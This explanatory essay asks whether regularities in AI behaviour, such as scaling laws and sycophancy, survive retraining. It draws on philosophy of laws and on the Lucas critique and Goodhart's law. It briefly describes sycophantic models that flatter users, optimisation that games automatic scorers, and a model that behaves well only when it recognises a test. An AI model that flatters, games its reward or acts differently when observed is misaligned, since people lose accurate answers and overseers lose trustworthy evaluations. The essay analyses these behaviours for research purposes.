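# Do regularities in AI behaviour hold when systems are trained to defeat them?

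## What counts as a regularity in AI behaviour, and how one can be defeated

Researchers keep finding patterns in artificial intelligence (AI) models. Prediction error falls smoothly as models grow, one model after another fails at certain tasks, and certain training data produce models with recognisable tendencies. Such a pattern is a regularity if it has held in all or nearly all cases observed so far. A law is a regularity that would still hold under a stated range of changes, so people can use it to predict cases they have not yet seen.

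The gap between the two is wide in AI because people build the systems under study. Developers choose a model's training data and objective, and they read the papers that report how earlier models failed. Some have good reason to remove a known pattern. Whether a regularity survives depends on what kind it is and how someone tries to remove it, and both depend on how developers make and test models.

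### How a language model is made

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines them as machine learning systems optimised to predict the next word in a sequence; "large" refers to the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. A 2024 article by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, *Embers of autoregression*, describes the procedure. The parameters start at random values. At each position in a passage the model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, so that after "I wrote a" a good model gives a high probability to "book" and a low one to "waffle". The training program compares this forecast with the word that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters so that the same input would give that word a higher probability. (Strictly,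 the units are tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes pieces of them.)

The usual measure of error is the loss. For a text of *n* words it is

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁),

the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that really followed. Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster would score zero.

This stage, pre-training, yields what developers call a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides it into two main techniques. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data, for instance examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning works from a score instead of from examples: the model produces an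 output, a scoring procedure rates it, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) writes the quantity to maximise as

J(θ) = E[r(o)],

the expected reward *r* of an output *o* that a model with parameters θ gives to a question drawn from the training set. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model supplies *r* after training on pairs of answers that people have compared. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a fixed rule supplies it, typically by checking the output against a known answer.

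*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of an openly released model family. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days of base training, on more than five trillion tokens, and about nine days of post-training, including repeated runs to find good settings. McCoy and colleagues had conjectured from this kind of imbalance that next-word prediction shapes a model more than the later stages do. The balance has since shifted, with recent gains in capability coming increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

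### How a model is tested

An evaluation tests a model to support a claim about its abilities or dispositions. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed or periodically renewed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The basic safeguard, standard in machine learning, is to train on one part of the data and report accuracy on the rest, so that a model cannot score well by memorising.

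That separation is hard to guarantee when training text is gathered from across the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many models may have trained on benchmark questions and that most developers neither track nor disclose this. It also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, further complicates testing.

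### Regularities of training, capability and disposition

Some regularities concern the training process itself. The best known is that the final loss of models within one architectural family follows a power law in computing power, amount of data and model size, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Researchers call such relations scaling laws, although they may not be laws in the stricter sense.

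Other regularities concern which tasks models can do and which they fail. McCoy and colleagues asked five models from 2023 and 2024 to carry out simple mechanical tasks, such as decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. How probable the decoded sentence is in English should make no difference to such a task, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. The researchers had predicted this effect from how next-word training works, which makes it stronger evidence than an effect found by trial and error. They concluded that some tasks are harder than others for language models, but expressly declined to conclude that the models cannot do them.

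A regularity of disposition concerns how a model tends to act when it could act otherwise. The standard example is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and adopt their opinions. *PARROT* (2025) summarises a test by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 models answered 10,404 queries, many of them requests for personal advice. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that the models protected the user's self-image an average of 45 percentage points more than human respondents did, and that in 48% of moral conflicts they affirmed whichever side the user took.

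One of these kinds of regularity can hold while another fails. A smooth fall in loss does not guarantee a smooth rise in any particular skill, and *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) warns that task performance often scales predictably but cannot be assumed to do so in every context. Dispositions are even further removed from loss, since a model may be able to contradict a user but seldom do it.

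### Four ways to defeat a regularity

A complete statement of a regularity has the form "every model in set M shows behaviour X under conditions C". In practice, M and C are often left implicit, and a case can fall outside them in more than one way.

The easiest way to defeat a regularity is to build test cases that it does not cover, which widens C without changing the model. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey many such results in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* and call them robustness failures, cases in which adequate performance turns out to be unstable. One group concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes. Early models largely failed the standard tests. Later ones, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, solved many of them, but their performance remained brittle when researchers made simple changes to the tasks. The claim that these models pass false-belief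 tests was therefore true of the published items but unreliable beyond them. Widening C can also defeat a regularity of failure. McCoy and colleagues used the plainest prompts, and they point out that prompting a model to reason step by step can raise its accuracy substantially. Anyone claiming that a model *cannot* do a task has to try the strongest prompting available, and even then, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is difficult to prove with high confidence that the model lacks the ability.

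A researcher can also deliberately train a model to violate the regularity. If every assistant tested so far agreed too readily with its users, for example, fine-tuning one on conversations in which the assistant corrects mistaken users might produce an exception. Researchers call a model a "model organism" when they build it to show a behaviour they want to study. Such a model is an existence proof, which shows that a certain kind of model is possible but not how often ordinary training would produce one. Theorists may accept such exceptions in advance. Simon and colleagues expect the theory of learning they hope for to fail in many small-scale or handcrafted cases, and they accept this for the sake of a simple account of the realistic ones.

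Developers defeat regularities more routinely when they train later models on the published failures of earlier ones. Pu, Zhao and Yin (2026) automated this process in *PAPER2LLM++*. Their system takes a paper that reports a failure and reruns the paper's test on the current model. It proceeds only if the failure persists. For a reported drop in score, this means that the 95% confidence interval for the drop lies wholly above zero. Another model then writes new training examples from the description of the failure, without access to the benchmark questions. If models reportedly overlook an added condition in a word problem, the new examples might pair a count of the pencils in six boxes of 12 (72) with a count after someone removes three from each box (54). The system tries several sets of examples in small temporary updates, and keeps one only if it reduces the failure without much damage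 to other skills.

Training on failures reported in 30 papers raised scores on held-out test questions for 24 of them, and the average gain across all 30 was 8.6 points. General ability fell by 0.3 points on average. Failures were easiest to reduce when examples were simple to write and answers simple to check, while failures of planning, retrieval and complex interaction were harder to reduce. Pu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between the gain and a score for how readily a finding converts into checkable training material, but they do not claim that the relationship is causal. Both models were small, with seven and eight billion parameters. The held-out questions came from the same benchmarks that had defined the failures, so the gains do not establish that the models would do better on new variations. Even so, the experiment suggests that training can often reduce a published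 failure, especially when examples are easy to write and check.

The remaining way to defeat a regularity is to train a model on a measure that depends on it. For example, human ratings can serve as a measure of accuracy if the answers people rate highly tend to be accurate. Once ratings become the training target, the model changes under optimisation pressure, the push of training or selection towards a higher score. If flattery also earns high ratings, the model can gain by flattering, and a high rating stops being good evidence of accuracy. *PARROT* summarises experiments by Sharma and colleagues that fit this description. Preference models, which stand in for human raters during training, gave extra weight to answers that matched the user's beliefs, and further optimisation strengthened this tendency.

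None of this requires the model to intend anything. Reinforcement learning makes whatever scored well more frequent, whether or not anything in the model represents the score. Sharma's experiments include one optimisation method, best-of-N selection, that never changes the model's parameters. A program draws N answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest score, so the answers that reach the user still drift towards whatever scores well. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for human well-being, explains sycophancy in the same way, arguing that assistants echo users more and more because echoing does well in evaluations with a short horizon.

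Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy arises this way. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages of three open model families (SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu) and concluded that training on preferences plays only a secondary role. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined the preference data and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement with the user was appropriate. The mechanism is sound, but the newer evidence weakens the claim that it is the main cause of sycophancy.

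### What a counterexample refutes

An account of a regularity should therefore state the range of changes over which it holds. It should list those changes, such as new test items, new training data, a new objective or heavy selection on the score, and for each one cite a case in which somebody made the change and checked whether the regularity held. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) examines sycophancy across 106 language models, a large sample for the field, but a sample of any size tells us little about a form of training that none of its models went through. Smaller changes than a new form of training can also matter. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* finds that parts of the experimental set-up may alter how performance scales even when the task and the validation data stay the same, and it advises investigators to check for themselves that a scaling law is present.

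How much a counterexample damages a claim depends on how the claim is worded. A single model that does not do X refutes "All models do X", even if the model is odd and took great effort to build. "Models trained in the usual way do X" is a claim about what the usual training produces, so a model trained specifically to avoid X does not refute it. To refute it, a critic would have to train models in the usual way and find that they fail to do X. If the claim is only that they *nearly always* do X, the critic would have to find this in more than a few of them.

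If the built counterexample has the same architecture as the ordinary models, then X does not follow from the architecture alone, and something in the usual data or objective must help to produce X or at least leave it in place. Because such a counterexample can be built, the narrower claim cannot provide assurance about a model whose maker had a motive to depart from the usual training recipe, though it can still be used to forecast the next release from a developer with a familiar one.

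Comparative claims are different because they can hold even as models improve. "Improbable answers are harder for language models than probable ones" is still true of a model that handles both fairly well, provided that a gap remains. But McCoy and colleagues could test the claim only on tasks where models still made a fair number of mistakes. Once a model makes almost none, those tasks can no longer reveal a gap, so the claim becomes untestable on them even though nobody has refuted it.

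Limiting the claim to ordinary training raises two problems. First, "ordinary training" must be defined without mentioning X; otherwise a defender can dismiss every awkward model as unusual, and nothing could show the claim to be false. Second, ordinary training changes, sometimes quickly. Ettinger and colleagues report that on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model scored 0.9%, while Olmo 3.1 Think, a model of the same size from the same developers, scored 78.1%. The newer model differs in its data, its training to write out long reasoning before it answers, and its reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. It does show that the statement "open models of this size fail at competition mathematics" stopped being true of ordinarily trained OLMo models from one generation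 to the next.

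## What philosophers and economists require of a law

A generalisation can be true in every case and still be accidental. Suppose that all the coins in someone's pocket are silver. If a copper penny had been in that pocket, it would still have been copper, not silver. All copper conducts heat, and if the handle of a pan had been copper, it would have conducted heat too. *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood* (Lange, 1999) starts from a similar pair of examples. A law supports counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise, while an accidental generalisation is supposed not to.

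People who rely on a regularity in AI need counterfactuals of this sort. They want to know how a model would respond to a request that nobody has yet sent, or how the next model would behave after a change in training. (Which patterns in a finite record deserve to be extended at all is a separate problem, known from Nelson Goodman's riddle of induction.)

The test is harder to apply than it looks, because accidents also support some counterfactuals. Lange observes that if all fifty pears on a tree are ripe, one more pear on the same tree would have been ripe too, since it would have had the same weather. But if the spring had been cooler, the pears might not have ripened. An account of laws therefore has to say in which other circumstances a generalisation must still hold to count as a law.

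### The trouble with "other things being equal"

Philosophers long took laws to be true, universal statements that support counterfactuals, with physics as the model, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011). Few generalisations in biology, psychology or economics are universal. Rising demand raises the price of a good, for example, but not where a government has fixed the price. The usual remedy is to add a ceteris paribus ("other things being equal") clause.

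The statement is false without the proviso, because exceptions exist, but adding the proviso risks making it empty, since "all As are Bs unless something interferes" may amount to "all As are Bs, except those that are not". The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in 1983 that physics has a similar difficulty. Snell's law, which describes how light bends on entering a new material, holds only for materials with the same optical properties in every direction. Most materials are not like that, but physicists still use the law to explain what happens in them.

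Suppose a chat assistant has, in every test so far, withdrawn a correct answer when the user objected, and its developer can change the training procedure at will. The claim "This developer's assistant withdraws correct answers when users object" becomes false as soon as a retrained version keeps its answer. Adding "unless training has changed this" protects the claim from refutation only because the claim then rules nothing out.

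Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed one way to give such provisos content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their proposal, anyone who asserts a law with a proviso commits to explaining each exception by some factor for which there is independent evidence. John Earman and John Roberts replied with an absurd law that meets this requirement: "other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity". Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and a chemist can confirm that structure independently.

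This objection is stronger for trained models, because almost any exception to almost any claim about them has an explanation somewhere in their training, and the developer's records may confirm it. Someone could defend "other things being equal, language models recommend tea over coffee" by pointing to the training data of each model that recommends coffee. Explaining every exception therefore does little to show that the claim was a good one.

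Some provisos do have testable content. A comparative proviso requires only that other factors stay the same between two situations, and an experimenter can arrange this by random assignment without knowing what all the factors are. For example, one could collect the assistant's correct answers, choose half at random to receive an objection, and compare how often the model withdraws its answer in each half. A difference would show that objections matter for this model on this population of questions, but not what happens after retraining. A proviso can also be testable if it names the conditions it excludes. The claim "Assistants give way to objections when their training rewarded agreement" is testable because it could turn out to be false.

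### Haavelmo's car

Economists in the 1940s knew a practical version of the problem. A simple relation would fit their data better than theory led them to expect, then break down on new data. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, used a car to explain why. Tests on a flat, dry road may show a very accurate relation between the position of the throttle and the car's maximum speed, which a driver could use to hold a chosen speed. But the relation does not explain how the car works inside, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little autonomy, a term he took from his teacher Ragnar Frisch. The laws of thermodynamics and friction have much more autonomy, because they describe how some parts of the car work whatever happens in the others.

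Haavelmo also defined autonomy formally. Let Ω be the class of all structures that might describe the economy in any practically conceivable situation, and let ω_A be the subclass in which relation A holds. A is more autonomous the larger ω_A is relative to Ω, on some measure of size, importance or credibility. He did not say how to choose the measure, so the definition clarifies the idea but does not yield a number.

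His example of interest rates is closer to the case of a retrained model. Suppose that prices rise when investment *I* exceeds saving *S*, so that the price level *P* changes at the rate

P′ = k(I − S).

Suppose also that the gap between investment and saving depends on how far the banks' interest rate *r* lies from a "normal" rate *r**, at which the two would balance:

I − S = −d(r − r*).

Both *k* and *d* are positive, so a rate above the normal one makes prices fall. Now let the banks follow a rule for a while, raising the rate whenever investment exceeds saving and lowering it in the opposite case: r′ = c(I − S), with *c* positive. Combining this rule with the first equation gives

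P′ = (k/c) r′.

As long as the banks keep to their rule, prices and interest rates rise together. An observer who knew only this relation might conclude that the banks could push prices up by raising the rate, the reverse of what the underlying equations imply. Haavelmo called such relations confluent, meaning that they result from combining several others. A confluent relation never has more autonomy than the relations it combines and usually has less, since a change in any of them can destroy it.

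The assistant's habit may have the same structure. "More training produces more agreement" could be a confluent relation, which holds only because training favours high scores and the scorers favour agreement. If the developer replaced the scorers, the relation might disappear, even though training would still favour high scores. This shows what kind of relation the habit could be but doesn't establish where it came from. Haavelmo would have classed the habit with the throttle relation, as useful for operating the present system but a poor guide to a rebuilt one.

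He also distinguished autonomy from persistence. A relation is persistent if it holds through the changes that actually occur, and autonomous to the degree that it would hold under changes that may never occur. If every developer trained with similar scores for ten years, assistants might give way to objections in every release, but we could still infer little from that record about what would happen if a developer used a different score. Haavelmo did not think a formal method could identify the more autonomous of two relations, because equations of identical form can differ in autonomy. Finding autonomous relations requires factual knowledge of the mechanism, and he called this work an art.

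### Invariance under intervention

The philosopher James Woodward turned Haavelmo's idea into an account of explanation. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, asks whether a relation between two variables, X and Y, would continue to hold if something changed X in the right way. He calls such a change an intervention. It has to meet four conditions:

- It changes the value of X, and nothing else accounts for that change.
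- The generalisation under test predicts that Y will change as a result.
- It affects Y only through X.
- It has no correlation with other causes of Y.

Falling air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm, so low readings predict storms well. But if someone set the needle at random, the readings would no longer predict storms. The relation is not invariant under interventions on the reading, so the reading does not explain the storm.

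In the assistant's case, X is whether the user objects and Y is whether the assistant withdraws its answer. Comparing ordinary conversations with and without objections would violate the last condition, because users object more often to answers that look doubtful, and the assistant might have withdrawn those answers anyway. An objection that came with a persuasive argument would violate the third condition, because the argument could change the answer by itself. Adding a bare "I don't think that's right" to randomly chosen conversations would come much closer to an intervention.

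On Woodward's account, a generalisation explains something only if it holds under some interventions on its own variables, however many other changes leave it intact. Among generalisations that meet this condition, those that hold under a wider range of changes give deeper explanations. Haavelmo's relation between a car's throttle and its speed meets the condition, since pressing the pedal does change the speed. But it fails on a hill, in a headwind, with different fuel or after a mechanic has cleaned the spark plugs, so it gives only a shallow explanation of the car's speed.

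This is how a relation with exceptions can still explain. To explain an outcome, on Woodward's view, is to show how it would have been different if the conditions had been different. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, does this for the pressure of a gas. If the temperature had been higher and the volume the same, the pressure would have been higher by an amount that the law specifies. The law breaks down at very high pressures, where forces between molecules matter. The van der Waals equation, which for one mole of gas is

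(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT,

adds constants for those forces and for the size of the molecules. It holds wherever the ideal gas law does and in some cases where that law fails, so it answers more questions. But the failure of the simpler law at high pressure does not spoil its explanation of what happens in a balloon.

Woodward answers the dilemma of provisos by stating the range where a relation holds separately from the relation itself. Physicists expect general relativity to fail at extremely small distances, below the Planck length. They could remove the exceptions by writing "above the Planck length" into its equations, but they would learn nothing new about why starlight bends near the sun. To explain the bending, they need to know that starlight lies within the range where the equations hold, but not exactly where that range ends. Nineteenth-century physicists explained electrical phenomena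 with Maxwell's equations long before anyone knew where those equations fail.

A researcher could likewise use the assistant's habit to explain why it withdrew a particular answer, as long as the model and the conversation lie within the tested range. The explanation would be sound but shallow. A safety researcher is more likely to ask why this model gives way when another does not, and the habit would not explain that.

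### Stability by degrees, and shielded arrangements

The philosopher of biology Sandra Mitchell goes further towards treating lawfulness as a matter of degree. In *Dimensions of Scientific Law* (2000) she argues that all scientific generalisations, including those of physics, depend on conditions that could have been otherwise, and that some of these conditions are more stable than others. Mendel's rule about the inheritance of genes depends on a mechanism of cell division that evolution produced. That mechanism is old and widespread, so biologists can rely on the rule across many species, although some genes are exceptions. Mitchell would have scientists ask what a generalisation depends on and how far those conditions extend in space and time, instead of asking whether it is a law.

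By this standard, the assistant's habit is less stable if it comes from one setting in the developer's training program than if it comes from text that every developer uses. It is less stable still if somebody has a reason to change that setting. Mitchell's approach suits a field in which such conditions vary so much. Its weakness is that stability alone does not separate relevant conditions from irrelevant ones. As Woodward points out, even "all the coins in Clinton's pocket are dimes" would remain true if Mars were in a different position. A generalisation's stability under many changes therefore matters little unless they include changes to the things it relates.

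Cartwright later takes a different view. In *The Dappled World* (1999) she argues that the regularities that laws describe are produced by what she calls nomological machines. A nomological machine is a fixed enough arrangement of parts, with stable enough capacities and in a stable enough environment, that produces regular behaviour when it runs repeatedly. The solar system is a natural example, but most are built by engineers and experimenters, who shield them from outside influences. On this view, a law describes what the arrangement does while it remains intact, and there is no reason to expect the same behaviour outside it.

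A deployed model fits this description unusually well. Its parameters are fixed, the developer supplies standing instructions, and a test typically adds a set format and a scoring rule. The tendency to withdraw answers is a regularity of that whole arrangement. Retraining replaces the machine with another, so the new behaviour is not an exception to the old law. In Cartwright's terms, the capacities of the parts might carry over, such as what a given kind of training data contributes to behaviour. That is a strong assumption for neural networks, because the same data may have different effects when combined with a different objective. Researchers would have to check it by putting the same part into several arrangements.

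### Lange's case for a difference in kind

Lange denies that laws and accidents lie on one continuum. He begins with the proposal, which he attributes to Haavelmo, that a law simply holds under a wider range of suppositions than an accident does. If that were right, a law would hold under every supposition under which an accident holds. Lange's counterexample is a table on which all the electrical wires happen to be copper. Had copper been an insulator, the wires on the table would still have been copper, but the law that copper conducts electricity would not have held, so neither range contains the other.

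He then looks for what is special about laws in whole sets of truths. Take a set that includes all its own logical consequences. Lange calls it stable if every member would still have been true under any supposition that is consistent with the set as a whole. (He limits the suppositions to ones that are not themselves about which statements are laws.) In symbols, with p > m for "had p been the case, m would have been the case", a set S is stable if

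p > m for every m in S and every p consistent with S.

He argues that the laws of nature form a stable set, and that adding an accidental fact makes the set unstable. Suppose that nobody ever strikes the matches in a certain book, so they all stay unlit for ever, and that the fact that they stay unlit is added to the laws. Someone striking a match is consistent with the enlarged set, because nothing in the set entails that the match is dry or that oxygen is present. But the match is in fact dry and oxygen is present, so it would have lit if someone had struck it. The added fact would then have been false, so the enlarged set is unstable.

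The same argument applies to any accident *a* added to the laws. Let *b* be an unrelated accident left out, and suppose that at least one of the two had been false. The enlarged set is stable only if, in every context, *a* would still have been true and *b* false, and there is usually no reason to expect that rather than the reverse. The only exception is the set of all truths, which is trivially stable because no false supposition is consistent with it.

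Lange allows for grades of necessity among the laws. Newton's laws of motion, for instance, might have held even if the electric force had been different. Of any two stable sets, one must contain the other. If neither did, some truth *m* would belong only to the first and some truth *n* only to the second. Had at least one of the two been false, the stability of the first set would require *m* to remain true, making *n* false, while the stability of the second would require *n* to remain true, which is a contradiction. But a set is either stable or not, so for Lange the line between law and accident is sharp.

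Those who think lawfulness comes in degrees have a good reply to the copper wire example. Woodward's threshold already excludes that generalisation, because putting a steel wire on the table would not turn it into copper. Above the threshold, he compares the ranges of changes under which two generalisations hold by size only where one range contains the other. Otherwise he asks which changes matter most to the science. One of his examples sets Maxwell's equations beside the law of a particular spring, which pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched. The spring's law fails if the spring gets too hot or is stretched in a way that deforms it. Maxwell's equations hold over a much larger and more clearly defined range, but Woodward sees only a difference of degree between the two, so he thinks the boundary of the word "law" is vague.

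Lange's argument also depends on judgements about what would have happened if *a* or *b* had been false, and these vary with context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites criticism on this point by Heather Demarest and Ned Hall. It also raises a worry that the argument is circular, since philosophers usually explain counterfactuals by means of laws. Lange answers that facts about what would have happened are basic and need no such explanation.

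I think the two sides are partly answering different questions.

Lange asks what makes a truth physically necessary, and Woodward asks which relations people can use to explain and control things. Answering Lange's question does not settle Woodward's for any relation that is not physically necessary, including every regularity in the behaviour of trained models.

### Whether "it can be trained away" counts against lawhood

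By Lange's strict standard, the assistant's habit is not a law, because the assistant could have been retrained without violating any law of nature, and the habit would not have survived. The standard rules out any behaviour that training can remove, so it does not help to distinguish a fragile regularity from a robust one.

In later work, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lange loosens the standard for the inexact sciences, requiring a set of generalisations to be stable only under the suppositions that matter to the science. For example, ecologists hold that the number of species *S* on an island grows with its area *A* according to S = cA^z, where *c* and *z* are constants for the kind of organism and the group of islands. The relation fails for chickens crowded on farms, but this does not count against it because farming lies outside the purposes of island ecology.

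On this looser standard, the answer depends on what the regularity is used for. Someone studying how people use the present assistant can set retraining aside and treat the habit as a law for that purpose, but someone who wants assurance about future versions cannot, because retraining is one of the changes they are asking about. The purpose has to be clear before exceptions are found. Lange compares an empty proviso to the boast of a runner who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile and, after each failure, adds a condition such as "except on this track".

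On Woodward's account, the answer depends on which generalisation is at stake. "When a user objects, this assistant withdraws its answer" relates two events in a conversation. If it holds under intervening to change whether the user objects, then its failure after retraining shows the limit of its range, and it still explains the assistant's behaviour within that range.

The problem with "All of this developer's assistants withdraw their answers" is that ownership does not produce the behaviour, rather than that the generalisation has a narrow range. In a similar example from Woodward, a museum hangs all its paintings by Sisley in room 18. Anyone who knows the policy can infer that a painting in another room is not a Sisley, but carrying a Sisley into room 17 would not make it move to room 18. Similarly, if the developer bought a firm whose assistant stands by its answers, the change of owner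 alone would not make that assistant withdraw them. The generalisation holds only while the developer keeps training its models in the same way.

A generalisation can also be about training itself, such as "rewarding agreement makes assistants more likely to withdraw correct answers". Training is one of the variables in this claim, so retraining with a different reward is a test of it, not an exception to it. If assistants withdrew correct answers less often after the developer stopped rewarding agreement, and nothing else relevant had changed, the result would support the claim. Finding no difference would count against it.

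If a developer can remove a behaviour at will, there must be a dependable relation between training and behaviour, and that relation is a better candidate for a law than the behaviour is. But the claim that developers can do this at will needs evidence, and Pu and colleagues could not raise scores for every published failure they trained on. New training data also tend to change several things at once, so it may be unclear which change made a retraining succeed. Even a well-tested relation may fail for a new architecture, and Haavelmo accepted that any system of relations might follow from a more basic one.

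The changes a regularity must withstand also depend on the field. Woodward notes that microeconomists accept relations that would fail if drugs or brain surgery stopped people from acting in their own interest, because such cases are rare in the populations they study. They are more concerned about relations that fail when people receive new information or face new incentives, which is the concern behind the Lucas critique of economic policy models. AI developers routinely change their models as drastically as surgery would change a person. So even if a regularity holds under every rewording of a prompt, it has not been tested against one of the most common ways it could fail until it is tested under a change in training.

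## Why regularities fail once people or systems respond to them

A regularity can fail because a model is retrained, but also because somebody has begun to rely on it. If a school admits pupils by their marks on a known test, parents pay for coaching in that test, and the marks come to reflect coaching as well as ability. This is adaptation, a change in behaviour that results from the use, measurement or publication of a regularity. Nobody has to intend the effect. In this example, the parents only want a place for their child.

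### Lucas's argument about economic policy

Economists met this problem when they used statistical models to compare policies. They estimated a model's equations from past data, fed in a proposed path for taxes or the money supply, and calculated the result. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such exercises could not, even in principle, give useful information about the effects of a new policy. He accepted that the same models forecast well over short periods. His argument, now known as the Lucas critique, has five steps:

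1. The equations summarise what households and firms do, such as how much they spend out of a given income.
2. Households and firms decide what to do partly on the basis of what they expect about future incomes, prices and taxes.
3. Their expectations depend on how the government usually behaves.
4. A new policy therefore changes their expectations, and with them the way they respond to incomes, prices and taxes.
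5. So the equations change with the policy, and a simulation that holds them fixed describes people who have not noticed it.

Lucas granted that people often fail to notice or understand a new policy, which could be raised as an objection to the fourth step. But he thought this gave the old equations no support. If people misunderstand a policy, economists do not know what those people will expect, and so have no reason to assume that behaviour will stay the same.

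One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. A firm sees the price of its own product rise but cannot tell at once whether all prices are rising. It takes part of the increase as a sign of stronger demand for its product, and produces more. For the whole economy this gives, in simplified form,

output = normal output + k × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose that *k* is 0.5 and that inflation has averaged 2% for years, so firms expect 2%. In the data, each extra percentage point of inflation goes with half a per cent more output. If the government tries to use this relation by holding inflation at 4% permanently, firms come to expect 4%, the gap between actual and expected inflation returns to zero, and output returns to normal. *k* itself also shrinks if the general price level becomes more volatile, because firms then attribute more of any price change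 to inflation.

Adaptation can also make a policy's effect larger than the old equations imply. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how a tax credit for investment affects firms' purchases of equipment, assuming that firms regard any credit as permanent. A firm that expects the credit to end soon has a reason to buy while it lasts. Lucas considered a credit that is absent for five years on average and then available for one. He calculated that introducing it would raise the stock of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the assumption of permanence implied, though he expected a more realistic treatment of delays to lower the figure somewhat.

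Lucas still thought economists could predict the effects of a stable, well-understood policy rule, because they could work out what people would expect under it. Those predictions require a relation that is more autonomous, in Haavelmo's sense, than the old equations.

The second step applies to the people who use, attack and retrain a language model, but not directly to a deployed model with fixed parameters, because such a model does not form new expectations when a company changes its policy.

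### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He later described this as a humorous, throwaway line, in an account reproduced in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018). Central banks had set targets for the growth of money, relying on past relations between money and the rest of the economy. Goodhart expected the oil shock and other upheavals of 1973–74 to weaken those relations, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. *What is Goodhart’s Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds that the remark is about real regularities, not spurious correlations, and specifically those that depend heavily on the institutions of the time when economists collected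 the data.

Luck could also explain Goodhart's observation. If the banks chose as targets the measures that had best fitted past data, some of those measures had probably fitted well by chance, and would have fitted later data less well even if nobody had acted on them. The common version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern and is consistent with both explanations.

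*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which pursuing a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal, can break the proxy's connection with that goal.

In the regressional mechanism, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. A developer who trains fifty nearly identical models and keeps the one with the best test score is selecting partly for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

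The extremal mechanism operates when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the relation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from AI. If longer answers were always better in the data used to train an automatic scorer, the scorer may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even when they are already far too long.

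The causal mechanism operates when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare it to carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In AI, informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but training a model to write longer answers can add words without adding information.

The adversarial mechanism requires another agent with its own goals, which acts on the proxy because it knows or expects that somebody will use it. One example would be a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

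According to Demski and Garrabrant, the mechanisms tend to appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimisation pressure increases. A proxy that works under mild selection may therefore fail under strong selection with little warning. The remedies also differ. For regressional error, one can lower each high score towards the average, with a larger reduction for noisier measures. This removes the predictable disappointment but does not always lead to a better choice. For extremal error, Demski and Garrabrant discuss choosing at random from the best fraction *f* of a set of options that people already trust. If the average error across the trusted set is at most *c*, the expected overestimate is at most *c/f*. With *c* at 0.02, this limit is 0.2 for the top tenth and 2 for the top hundredth. They also point out that the method does not specify how to obtain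 a trusted set.

### A measure that equals the goal plus an error

A simple model shows how much damage selection can do. Let the measure *M* equal the goal *G* plus an error *X*:

M = G + X.

Suppose first that *G* and *X* are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Among options that score *m*, the average value of the goal is

m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)) = m/2.

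The goal keeps rising, but at half the rate of the measure. In the top 1% of options by *M*, the measure averages about 3.8 and the goal about 1.9. The highest-scoring option still has the highest expected value of the goal, though the measure overstates it. The measure is less useful for comparing options within the top 1%, where the correlation between *M* and *G* is about 0.30, down from 0.71 across all options.

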